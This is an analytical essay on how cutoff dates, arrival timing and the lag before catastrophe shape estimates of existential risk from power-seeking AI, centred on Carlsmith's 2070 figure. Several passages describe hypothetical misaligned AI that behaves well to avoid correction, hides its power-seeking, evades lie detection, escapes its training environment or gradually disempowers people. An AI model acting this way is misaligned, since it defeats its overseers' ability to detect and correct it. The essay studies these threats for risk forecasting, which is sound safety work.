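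I think later arrival is probably safer over the next decade or two, because AI safety is a small, young field and researchers would learn a great deal in eight more years. The case for 2090 over 2060 is weaker, and it is hard to be confident about dates that distant. By 2060 the easier research would be done, and the companies, governments and methods involved could all be different.

A late arrival date can also be a sign of lower risk without being the cause of it. If AI arrives late because progress is difficult, takeoff will probably be slow for the same reason, and a forecaster should count that as evidence of lower risk. But deliberately waiting ten years to start wouldn't make progress more difficult in this sense. Delay is also only one part of Plan A, a proposal that Rodriguez and Cox summarise as about a decade of slower and more transparent AI development. *AI 2027's author returns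 with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. His organisation gives 75% for a takeoff at full speed, but the difference can't be attributed entirely to the extra years, because Plan A also includes an international agreement with inspections.

### An example with three arrival windows

Invented numbers can show the effect on an overall estimate. Suppose a forecaster divides the next century into three windows and thinks that APS systems are less dangerous the later they arrive. For simplicity, any catastrophe happens in the same window as arrival. In the last two columns, the forecaster moves 20 percentage points of probability from the middle window to the earliest one.

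| APS systems arrive | Probability | Risk if they arrive then | Adds to overall risk | Probability after the move | Adds after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2045 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 2045 to 2070 | 35% | 6% | 2.1% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 2070 to 2120 | 20% | 3% | 0.6% | 20% | 0.6% |

The remaining 15% is the chance that they don't arrive by 2120. The fall in risk is not extreme by the standards of Bostrom's equation. Between the midpoints of the windows, the risk falls by about 4% a year at first and a little under 2% a year later.

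Before the move, the overall risk rises from 6.6% by 2070 to 7.2% by 2120. The risk conditional on arrival falls from 10.2% (6.6 divided by 65) to 8.5% (7.2 divided by 85), because it is an average and the extra fifty years add safer arrivals. An estimate conditional on arrival therefore still depends on the cutoff date. Two people who agree about every row of the table could appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is because one used 2070 and the other used 2120.

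The move leaves the chance of arrival by 2070 at 65%, but it raises the overall risk by 2070 from 6.6% to 8.4% and the conditional risk from 10.2% to 12.9%. Each percentage point moved from the middle window to the earliest one adds 0.09 points to the overall risk, because the risk given arrival is 15% in the earliest window and 6% in the middle one.

If the sceptics in the previous section are right, earlier arrival lowers the risk instead of raising it. Swapping the 15% and the 6%, so that arrival before 2045 is the safer case, gives an overall risk by 2070 of 7.1%. Moving the same 20 points of probability to before 2045 then lowers it to 5.3%. Two forecasters who both learn that AI is coming sooner than they thought could therefore revise their risk estimates in opposite directions.

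For a forecaster who thinks early arrival is more dangerous, the recent shortening of timelines raises both the probability of arrival by 2070 and the risk given arrival. Suppose the forecaster now gives a 95% chance of arrival before 2045 and a 3% chance of arrival from 2045 to 2070. Multiplying the new total of 98% by the old conditional risk of 10.2% gives an overall risk of about 10%. Calculating the risk separately for each row and adding the results gives 14.4%, because almost all of the probability is now in the most dangerous row.

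A single probability of arrival by 2070 leaves out how that probability is spread over the years before 2070. In this example a 65% chance of arrival is compatible with an overall risk of 3.9%, if all of it falls after 2045, and of 9.8%, if all of it falls before. To get from a forecast of arrival to an estimate of risk, someone needs a probability for each arrival date and a level of danger for each:

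overall risk by 2070 = sum over arrival dates up to 2070 of P(arrival at that date) × P(catastrophe by 2070, given arrival at that date)

Carlsmith chose his 40% estimate for alignment difficulty with fifty years of research in mind. A reader who replaces only his 65% timeline estimate with their own forecast keeps that assumption. Someone who expects APS systems by 2030 also has to reconsider the 40%, assuming only nine years of research.

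## The time between feasible systems and a completed catastrophe

If APS systems arrive at a given date, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 depends on how likely they are to ever cause one and how likely it is to be complete by 2070. Systems that arrive in 2068 could be extremely dangerous and still add almost nothing to the 2070 estimate, because nearly every catastrophe they caused would be completed after 2070.

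The lag is the time from the systems' arrival to a completed catastrophe. If the lag is a few months, the cutoff date matters only for systems that arrive just before it. If it is several decades, a 2070 cutoff leaves out a large share of the risk even when systems arrive early.

### Feasible, built and deployed

The first premise requires only that APS systems be feasible, and the second adds only that people have strong incentives to build and deploy them. Carlsmith implies, but does not state, that someone builds them. Deployed systems first appear in the fourth premise, where some of them seek power in unintended ways.

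People sometimes leave a feasible technology unused for a long time. Carlsmith's examples are human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. He expects APS systems to be harder to resist. To illustrate, he imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and will work for food and entertainment. Scientists might keep them in a laboratory at first, but if the chimps could design a vaccine during a pandemic or win someone a senate race, somebody would use them, and anyone who refused would fall behind. On this view, the first deployment would come soon after APS systems became feasible. The first disastrous deployment could take longer, because the number of people able to build such systems grows over time and the least careful may not be the first.

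Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves development and testing and gains influence over the real world, even if it acts only through people who follow its instructions. He treats this as a single moment for simplicity, though developers often extend a system's influence gradually. He also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains power before anyone has released it. In that case, there may be no delay between building and deployment.

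Only Carlsmith's credences in the fourth and fifth premises, 65% and 40%, can reflect the chance that these delays push a catastrophe past 2070. His 20% doubt about the second premise concerns whether agentic planning is useful enough, and the third premise concerns how hard it is to build safe systems.

It is unclear whether Carlsmith's estimates for these two premises allow for a disaster that is under way in 2070 but unfinished. He doesn't list this possibility among his reasons for doubting them, which are that people may act on early warnings, that the systems may have limited abilities or short-term goals, and that companies will want to avoid such expensive mistakes. But he does say that his numbers are for 2070 in particular, so he may have allowed for it without mentioning it.

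### What takes time after deployment

A misaligned system may behave well for years after people deploy it. If it has long-term goals, Carlsmith points out, openly seeking power may not yet be worth the risk of being caught and corrected. That could change later, for example if other misaligned systems disrupt civilisation so badly that cooperating with people no longer serves the system's goals. Until then, the system would look like a success. A system with short-term goals has much less reason to wait, but it also gains less from power that takes years to acquire.

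Carlsmith expects small accidents to serve as warnings, but these could become rarer as systems improve, even if the underlying problem is no closer to a solution, because more capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice. He also thinks the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, because a system clever enough to see the benefits of power may soon be clever enough to hide that it wants power. A long lag could therefore consist mostly of years without visible warnings.

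After the first serious damage, people will try to correct the problem. Some responses, such as recalling a product, are quick, but others take decades. Carlsmith compares the slow ones to the response to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021. Attempts at correction can also delay a catastrophe without removing the danger. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, so the visible problem disappears and a worse one may appear years later.

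The last step is from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Systems seeking more computing power may need chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and take time to build. New weapons or manufacturing methods may require laboratories and physical experiments. Wherever the economy still runs on human labour, the systems have to pay, persuade or threaten people to do the work. This step will be shorter if people have already automated most factories, vehicles and weapons. It could be much longer if people and AI systems agree to share power. Carlsmith doubts such an arrangement would be stable, but it might last for decades.

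A catastrophe could still be unfinished at any of these stages in 2070. If misaligned systems are still behaving well then, the fourth premise is false, just as it would be if alignment had succeeded. If they do a trillion dollars of damage in 2060 but don't finish disempowering humanity until 2080, the first four premises are true by 2070 and the fifth is false.

### A formula for the lag

The formula from the previous section needs one more factor to separate danger from timing:

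risk by T = sum over arrival dates a of P(a) × q(a) × P(lag is shorter than T − a)

T is the cutoff date, and P(a) is the probability that APS systems arrive at date a. The eventual risk, q(a), is the probability that systems arriving at date a ever cause an existential catastrophe. The last factor is the share of those catastrophes completed by T.

Suppose that the eventual risk is 10% whenever the systems arrive, and that half of the catastrophes are complete within 15 years of arrival, half of the rest within the next 15, and so on. These numbers are invented, since nobody has data on the lag between arrival and a completed catastrophe. If systems arrive in 2035, about 80% of the catastrophes are complete within the 35 years to 2070, so the risk by 2070 is 8.0%. If systems arrive in 2065, only about 21% are complete within the remaining five years, and the risk by 2070 is 2.1%. The risk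 by 2070 is almost four times as high for the earlier arrival, even though the eventual risk is the same.

With the same lag, the risk implied by Carlsmith's credences depends heavily on what he meant by them. Suppose he thought that APS systems, if they arrived by 2070, were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2070. About 54% of eventual catastrophes would then be complete by 2070. If his conditional risk of 7.9% counted only catastrophes complete by 2070, the eventual conditional risk is 14.5%. If it counted catastrophes completed at any time, the eventual conditional risk is 7.9%, and his overall risk by 2070 should have been 2.8% instead of 5.1%.

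The halving pattern also slightly overstates the risk from late arrivals, because it makes the first year after arrival the most dangerous. A catastrophe that needs several steps in sequence is unlikely to happen that quickly. Suppose the average lag is still just under 22 years but consists of five steps that each follow the halving pattern and average a little over four years. The risk by 2070 from arrival in 2035 rises to 9.1%, because very long lags are now rarer. The risk from arrival in 2065 falls to less than 0.1%, because all five steps would have to fit into five years.

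### Fast and slow routes to disempowerment

How much the cutoff matters depends on how quickly AI could disempower humanity. The table keeps the eventual risk at 10% and varies the time it takes for half of the remaining catastrophes to be completed.

| Half of the remaining catastrophes are complete every | Risk by 2070 if systems arrive in 2035 | If they arrive in 2055 | If they arrive in 2065 |
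|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| 15 years | 8.0% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 40 years | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The two-year row fits the view that AI will improve itself very rapidly and then seize control. On that view, the risk by 2070 is nearly the same as the eventual risk unless systems arrive in the last few years before 2070. In the 40-year row, the 2070 figure leaves out more than half of the eventual risk even if systems arrive in 2035.

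*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of theories about gradual AI catastrophe, lists Carlsmith among the writers who describe AI systems rapidly seizing control. He fits the top row less clearly than that suggests. He doesn't assume a fast takeoff and says serious risks can arise without one. He also thinks a system could gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by selling valuable goods and services.

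*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a slow loss of control in more detail. It begins when companies let AI make decisions because doing so saves time or money. The work soon moves too fast for people to follow, so companies need more AI to keep up. Each decision seems sensible, but eventually people have little say in how the economy runs. The report also describes a much faster route, in which automated AI research outruns the safeguards around it.

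*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the slow route to governments and culture. It argues that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, who spend it on what they want. Governments depend on taxes from citizens' labour, which gives them a reason to represent those citizens. If AI does the work, both links weaken, and companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence policy in favour of more automation. People might remain rich for a long time while losing influence, so their prosperity could hide the loss.

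This process probably belongs nearer the bottom row than the top, because it requires employers, tax systems and political habits to change worldwide. It could still happen faster than that suggests. Kulveit and colleagues note that such institutions have sometimes changed radically within years, and companies may stop training people for a job before AI can do it.

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out much of the risk from gradual disempowerment because it excludes catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Moving his cutoff from 2070 to 2200 wouldn't change this. The cutoff does matter for a mixed case, in which misaligned systems deliberately encourage people to depend on them and never need a coup.

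A slow catastrophe is also difficult to date. Suppose APS systems arrive in 2040, and people lose any realistic chance of regaining control in 2065 but still appear to be in charge until 2080. Under the definition of an existential catastrophe, the date should be 2065, because that is when humanity loses most of its potential. But people might not recognise the loss until 2080, and a forecaster who pictures disempowerment as visible would leave this case out of an estimate of the risk by 2070. Two forecasters could agree about every event and still disagree about whether it counts as a catastrophe by 2070. A sudden takeover leaves much less room for this disagreement, because people would lose control and notice the loss at about the same time.

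### Postponement mistaken for prevention

Suppose a policy delays the arrival of APS systems from 2035 to 2055 and changes nothing else. With the 15-year halving pattern, the risk by 2070 falls from 8.0% to 5.0%. The eventual risk is still 10%, so the policy has only moved three percentage points of risk from before 2070 to after it. If the lag consists of five steps, the apparent improvement is larger, from 9.1% to 2.7%.

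The estimated risk by 2070 can fall even when a policy makes AI more dangerous. If the twenty-year delay raised the eventual risk from 10% to 15%, perhaps because less careful developers took the lead, the risk by 2070 would be 7.5%, still below the original 8.0%. The 2070 figure would rise only if the delay pushed the eventual risk above 16%.

Most real delays would probably change both the timing and the danger, since extra time may make alignment easier. If the same delay lowered the eventual risk by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, the risk by 2070 would halve, from 8.0% to 4.0%. Someone who judged the policy by the 2070 figure would therefore greatly overestimate its effect on the eventual risk.

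Postponing a catastrophe from 2060 to 2080 would matter a great deal to people alive now, who could have another twenty years of ordinary life. But the usual reason for treating existential catastrophes as a special category is that they destroy humanity's long-term future, and a twenty-year delay hardly reduces that loss.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland argues that the harder task is to reach a lasting safe state. His point applies here too. If a world has avoided catastrophe by 2070 only because its misaligned systems are still waiting, it has not reached such a state.

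The same problem arises when the delay comes after feasible systems arrive. A law that kept these systems out of use for twenty years would delay any completed catastrophe by twenty years, so it would lower the 2070 risk estimate by as much as a twenty-year delay in their arrival. To judge any slowdown, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate the eventual risk with and without it, as well as the risk by a fixed year.

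### A proposed waiting period for new models

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, outlines legislation. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. One of his proposals is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

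Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time the rule would gain. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model, it would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work, by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

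Anthropic has taken smaller steps. It has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland estimates would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if it lasted throughout takeoff. It also postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In Lifland's model, a six-week postponement like this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

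Even the longest of these delays would barely change an estimate for 2070. If APS systems would otherwise arrive at the start of 2030, with an eventual risk of 10% and the 15-year halving pattern, a five-month delay would lower the 2070 estimate by about 0.03 percentage points. If researchers used those five months to reduce the eventual risk from 10% to 9.9%, that reduction alone would lower the estimate by nearly three times as much. The case for the waiting period therefore depends almost entirely on what people do with the time. Amodei's argument is consistent with this, because he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

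In Gan's model of takeoff, a one-month pause at the very start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety research, raises the chance of survival from 25% to about 28%. If the company also switches its computing power for other research to safety research, the gain more than doubles. The benefit comes from what researchers learn. Pausing also carries a risk, because people continue to use the current AI model, which is dangerous. Late in takeoff, that AI is so capable, and so little of the remaining danger can still be avoided, that pausing does more harm than good. With the usual share of safety research, pausing becomes harmful on balance after about 16 months of an 18-month takeoff.

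Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he wants development to continue at a slower pace. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably also require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a slowdown of a few months would leave most of the eventual risk in place.

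Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban that lasted would prevent catastrophes by lowering the probability that the most dangerous systems ever arrive, but if a later Congress repealed it in 2055, it would have postponed those catastrophes instead. The pause would reduce the eventual risk only if the safeguards worked, and a forecast that stops at 2070 could look much the same whether they did or not.

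## Whether risk after 2070 is counted as zero

Carlsmith's 5% doesn't assume that the danger ends in 2070. Someone who thinks humanity will be permanently safe after 2070 and someone who thinks it is doomed by 2500 could both put the risk by 2070 at 5.1%. Carlsmith would have given a higher number for a later date, or if he had assumed that people had developed sufficiently advanced systems.

People in effect count risk after 2070 as zero when they quote Carlsmith's 5% as "the risk from AI" without the date. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Ryan Carey grouped Carlsmith with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a 2008 survey, among others, as putting AI risk at about 3%, and contrasted them with AI safety researchers, at about 30%. But Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, the survey's stops at 2100, and 80,000 Hours' range of 1–10% covered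 the hundred years from 2017.

The omission matters most when someone uses the 5% estimate to decide how much to spend on AI safety. A catastrophe in 2080 would destroy almost as much of humanity's future as one in 2060, but a funder who multiplies the value of that future by 5% gives the 2080 catastrophe no weight.

### What the other 95% contains

The risk after 2070 depends on what the world is like in the 95% of cases where no catastrophe has happened by then. Carlsmith's credences help describe those cases because they give the probability that his argument fails at each premise. For example, he gave APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible and, if they are, a 20% chance that the incentives to build them are weak, so the argument has a 13% chance of failing at the second premise.

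The table divides his whole 2021 estimate this way. He doesn't sort the cases himself, so the last column is a judgement based on his reasons for doubting each premise.

| Situation in 2070 | Probability | Is the danger over? |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible | 35% | No, almost all of this is delay |
| They are feasible, but incentives to build them are weak | 13% | Perhaps, though incentives can change |
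| Incentives are strong, but safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones that look fine | 31.2% | Mostly, if safety methods keep working on stronger systems |
| Safe systems are much harder to build, but there has been no high-impact failure | 7.3% | Probably not |
| There have been high-impact failures, but no full disempowerment | 8.1% | Only if people have removed the causes |
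| AI has disempowered humanity, but this is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3% | Yes, the outcome is already permanent |
| Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | It has already happened |

Very little of the 35% can be probability that APS systems will never be feasible. Carlsmith expects that people will eventually be able to create artificial agents as capable as themselves or more so, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption stops scientific progress. If there are no APS systems in 2070, the dangerous period most likely still lies ahead.

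The 13% for weak incentives is harder to divide. If collections of specialised systems turn out to be better than strategic planners at nearly everything, that advantage could be permanent. But Carlsmith lists two ways planners could appear even if nobody particularly wants them, and either could happen after 2070. Training a planner may be the most efficient way to get some other valuable ability, or planning may emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

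The 31.2% is the closest thing in the table to success, but the standard is lower than it may seem. In the same forum discussion, Carlsmith said that when he started writing the report, he pictured the task as giving AI systems goals that would stay safe however capable the systems became. As he wrote, he came to think that systems only needed to avoid seeking power in the situations they actually meet, which developers might achieve partly by limiting what the systems can do. That is easier, but developers have to achieve it again whenever capabilities or circumstances change, and methods that work on the systems of 2065 might not work on those of 2090.

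A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* described another way this case could go wrong later. Suppose alignment is easy for society at large, but a reckless teenager could build powerful AI in a basement. Carlsmith's third premise would be false, because safe systems wouldn't be much harder to build, but someone could still build a dangerous one by ignoring the precautions. This would become more likely over time if powerful AI became cheaper to build.

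In the next two cases, safe systems are much harder to build and humanity has avoided the worst outcome. The 7.3% covers worlds where nothing has yet gone very wrong, perhaps because developers have been careful or because misaligned systems are still waiting for a better opportunity. That may change. One of Carlsmith's reasons for concern, as Garfinkel summarised it in his answers to Open Philanthropy's reviewer questions, is that as more groups decide independently whether to use risky systems, it becomes more likely that one of them misjudges the danger or doesn't care about it.

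The 8.1% covers worlds where misaligned systems have done at least a trillion dollars of damage and people have contained them. Carlsmith thinks disasters on that scale could provoke extreme responses, such as worldwide bans on some kinds of automated system. He mentions that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, so the effects of a bad enough disaster can last for decades. But he says people would have to stop the problem "from re-arising". That probably means dealing with at least one of its causes: the difficulty of alignment, the incentive to deploy systems anyway, or the number of people able to do so. Garfinkel adds, in a summary Carlsmith accepted as broadly right, that developers might fix the causes of earlier disasters without doing much to prevent different ones from the next generation of systems.

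In some of these worlds, people might have accepted sharing power with AI systems they can no longer correct. But as Carlsmith points out, systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

Only the 0.3% outcome is clearly final. In it, humanity has permanently lost control but the future still goes well, for instance because the AI systems have good lives or partly share human values.

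The 35%, 7.3% and 8.1% add up to 50.4%, so slightly more than half of Carlsmith's 95% chance of no catastrophe by 2070 comes from worlds where the danger either hasn't arrived or is still present.

### Is 95% too confident?

This division helps in judging the best-known objection to the estimate. Rob Bensinger, the commenter who pointed out that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence of no disaster, thought the world looked like one where the disaster happens unless something surprising prevents it. He asked what evidence could raise the probability above about 6% if the evidence available in 2021 couldn't. He also considered 5% as bold a prediction as 95%, rather than a more modest one.

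Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that "happens" and "doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when an event is very specific, because most events as specific as people building an AI that permanently disempowers them never occur. The argument for taking this one seriously requires several things to be true, including that people can build such an AI by the relevant date. Gregory Lewis added that people who forecast geopolitical events tend to overestimate the chance that something happens, and that breaking the event into steps usually corrects this.

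Both replies are more convincing for a near date than for a distant one. Most feared wars don't break out in any given year, but that is weak evidence about whether they ever will. Christiano's point about specific events still applies over five centuries, but one of his conditions, that the technology arrives in time, becomes much easier to meet.

Carlsmith took the objection seriously and said that 5% might be too low, though it sometimes seemed too high to him. He didn't accept that a low probability was strange in itself. He argued that if Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, people should doubt his next one, even if it later proves right. Asked what evidence would change his mind, Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if the doubts he had listed turned out to be weaker than he thought. The first of those doubts was that capable AI might take longer to arrive. Rohin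 Shah answered the same question by listing features of a world where he would expect doom, such as a nuclear war soon after 1945, planes that crash much more often and people who devote far more of their lives to gaining power.

If Bensinger means that nobody should be 95% sure humanity can handle advanced AI, he is right, but Carlsmith's estimate doesn't imply that much confidence. Carlsmith gave only a 44% probability that APS systems would be feasible and that either there would be little reason to build them or safe ones would not be much harder to build than unsafe ones.

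The objection is stronger for what happens after APS systems arrive, since Carlsmith later judged his 92% confidence on that point too optimistic. Even here, about 24 of the 92 percentage points come from worlds where safe systems are much harder to build and people have only avoided catastrophe so far.

Bensinger's own estimate had no cutoff date. He put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, assuming that the first AI systems to match top human thinkers in two unrelated hard sciences are as opaque as those of 2020, and that nothing has upended the world order by then. Carlsmith's 5% isn't directly comparable, because it has a cutoff date and includes the chance that capable AI doesn't arrive. But his estimate conditional on arrival was still only 7.9%, so differences in dates and conditions explain very little of the gap.

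### How much later catastrophes could add

If the 35% of worlds without APS systems in 2070 all get them eventually, and the systems are as dangerous then as they would have been earlier, the 7.9% conditional risk applies to those worlds too. That adds 2.8 percentage points, for a total risk of 7.9%. The total equals the conditional risk because every world is assumed to get the systems.

If an existential catastrophe also eventually happens in a tenth of the worlds where alignment is hard and people had avoided full disempowerment by 2070, the risk rises by 1.5 percentage points to 9.4%, because those worlds make up 15.4% of the total. The figure of a tenth is invented to show how much a modest rate of later failure matters. The next table gives some alternatives.

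| What happens after 2070 | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe ever happens after 2070 | 5.1% |
| APS systems eventually arrive everywhere, but late arrivals are half as dangerous | 6.5% |
| APS systems eventually arrive everywhere and are equally dangerous | 7.9% |
| The same, plus later catastrophe in a tenth of the worlds where alignment is hard and people had avoided full disempowerment | 9.4% |
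| The same, plus later catastrophe in a tenth of the worlds where safe systems were not much harder to build | 12.6% |

The last assumption adds 3.1 points, twice as much as the one before it, because Carlsmith gave so much probability to alignment not being much harder. Whether success at alignment lasts is therefore the most important thing to know about the years after 2070. If it always lasts, but half of the worlds where alignment is hard eventually end in catastrophe, the total risk is 15.6%.

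These totals are slightly too low even under their own assumptions, because they include delayed failures only when APS systems arrive by 2070. If systems that arrive later can also fail after a delay, the 9.4% becomes 10.3%.

The assumption that late arrivals are equally dangerous could be too pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith asked Soares how his estimates would change if artificial general intelligence came after 2070, and Soares replied that the odds would be much better. Soares put the risk by 2070 at 77%, and his total would be 90% if he considered systems that arrive later equally dangerous. His answer implies a total between 77% and 90%, if he thinks the systems will arrive eventually. Including later arrivals adds at most 13 points because he had already given the systems an 85% chance of arriving by 2070.

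David Wallace's estimate is much more sensitive to this choice, because he gives a 90% chance that APS systems will still not be feasible in 2070. His 1.7% could be almost all of his total risk estimate or only a tenth of it.

Carlsmith never gave his own estimate of the total risk, including risk after 2070. He came closest in a reply to Bensinger, who believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical problems in AI safety. Carlsmith noticed that this claim had no deadline. He said that a figure above 10% was within his own range, "especially if we don't restrict to pre-2070 scenarios". Because that range ran from 0.1% to 40%, his reply shows little more than that he would raise his estimate if later risk were included.

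### One-off risk and recurring risk

All these totals are finite because they are based on the substantial assumption that each world faces a limited amount of danger, after which it is either lost or safe. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk, and which kind applies determines how an estimate changes as its horizon lengthens.

A recurring risk, which Bostrom calls a state risk, comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example that if nobody learns to deflect asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029, because there is one more year for one to happen. A one-off risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk and Ord a transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally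 depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a one-off risk.

Bostrom illustrates the difference by comparing building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery carries a high risk of death on one day, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years. Without surgery, the risk of death on any given day is small, but it accumulates until the patient dies.

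Bostrom mentions a 2024 model by Jones in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction in every year that people use it. The total risk therefore keeps rising for as long as they use it, and there is no year after which they are safe.

To see how much this matters, suppose that Carlsmith's 5.1% was spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. The hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, would be about 0.11%. Continuing at that rate gives:

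risk by year T = 1 − (1 − 0.0514)^((T − 2021)/49)

The table compares this with a one-off risk and with a hazard rate that falls by 2% a year after 2070.

| | By 2070 | By 2100 | By 2200 | By 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk | 5.1% | at most 7.9% | at most 7.9% | at most 7.9% |
| Recurring risk, constant hazard rate | 5.1% | 8.2% | 17.5% | 65% |
| Recurring risk, hazard rate falling by 2% a year after 2070 | 5.1% | 7.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% |

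The three rows are identical in 2070, so even an accurate estimate for that year would not help a reader decide which row is right. The rows are still close together in 2100, but by 3000 the constant hazard rate produces a risk more than eight times the limit for a one-off risk. Given enough time, a constant hazard rate makes catastrophe practically certain.

The constant rate is also probably too low for someone who thinks the risk is recurring. It starts in 2021, but APS systems pose no danger until people can build them. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that if these systems arrive by 2070, they are equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030. They would then have existed for an average of only twenty years by 2070, so a conditional risk of 7.9% implies a hazard rate of about 0.42% per year of their existence. At that rate, the overall risk would be 12% by 2100 and 30% by 2200, even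 without counting systems that arrive after 2070.

Ord's view falls between treating the risk as a single step and treating it as a permanent condition. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity is walking along a narrow ledge, in what he thinks is the most dangerous period it will ever face. On this view, the risk recurs throughout that period, but the period eventually ends. He thinks the hardest step is surviving the next few centuries, so even if he is right, the period may last long after 2070.

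Carlsmith's argument includes both temporary and continuing risk. Much of what he worries about, such as developers who don't yet understand what they have built, should be worst around the time APS systems arrive. But people will go on building new systems afterwards, and each generation could fail in new ways if nobody has solved alignment in general. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, because the first bomb took only a few years to build but the risk of nuclear war has risen and fallen with international politics ever since.

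The hazard rate after 2070 therefore depends on whether people have dealt with the causes of the risk. If they have safety methods that work on AI of any strength, or if safe AI systems reliably prevent anyone from building dangerous ones, the rate could be close to zero. If they are still testing each new model and hoping the tests catch everything, the rate could stay the same or rise as more people become able to build dangerous models. A constant rate for a thousand years is unlikely in either case, so the 65% is best read as a warning against extrapolating the rate that far.

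The two kinds of risk also call for different policies. With a recurring risk, every year of delay adds danger, which is a reason to reduce it quickly. With a one-off risk, there is no general presumption for or against postponing the transition, and waiting makes sense only if people use the time to make it safer.

### Lifland's objection about stable states

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing makes people underestimate the risk after 2070. In his review of the draft, he compares the problem to a strategy board game, where good players look for a position from which they are very likely to win, instead of spending the whole game trying to avoid losing in the next few turns. He thinks people should likewise estimate the chance of reaching a situation in which an AI catastrophe has become extremely unlikely.

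His ultimate example is a future in which aligned AI systems are so well established that there is almost no chance of anyone creating misaligned ones that could threaten them. A more modest position might be enough for a while, in which the major developers could agree to slow down, use safe, less capable AI to watch for dangerous systems, and do a great deal of alignment research.

The two framings should give the same answer when they cover the same period, since humanity either suffers a catastrophe or doesn't. Lifland's point is that the framing can still affect people's estimates. Someone who asks whether humanity will reach safety thinks of all the developers who would have to be careful or be stopped, year after year, and may estimate a much higher probability of failure than someone who pictures a single dangerous system. His own estimate was 35–40% for any existential catastrophe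 caused by AI and 30% for Carlsmith's scenario.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-optimal future would be too broad, because it would include people misusing aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, and threats unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters how likely humanity is to reach a state where nobody deploys AI systems that disempower it, and that his report could have emphasized the need for such a state more.

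Lifland answered that a stable state doesn't have to be a good one. A world could be secure against AI takeover and still be poor or unjust, so someone can ask whether it is stable without settling everything else. That seems right, and it answers most of Carlsmith's worry about breadth. Carlsmith's 2070 estimate leaves out this stability. It counts two worlds that reach 2070 without a catastrophe as equally successful, even if one has a hazard rate near zero and the other has only just contained its misaligned systems.

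### Why stop at a near date anyway

One reason to estimate the risk by 2070, even if the total risk is what matters, is that people can eventually check the forecast and can compare the world with each of Carlsmith's premises along the way. No number of safe years could prove that an estimate for all of future time was too high, although a catastrophe could show that it was too low.

Long-range forecasts also have very little to support them. Carlsmith told Bensinger that he would take higher estimates more seriously if they came from people with a well-established record of predicting such events decades ahead. Nobody has such a record for fifty years or longer. He also had a general sense that such specific visions of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed. That doubt should grow the further ahead a forecast looks, but it applies to confident predictions of safety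 in 2300 as much as to predictions of disaster.

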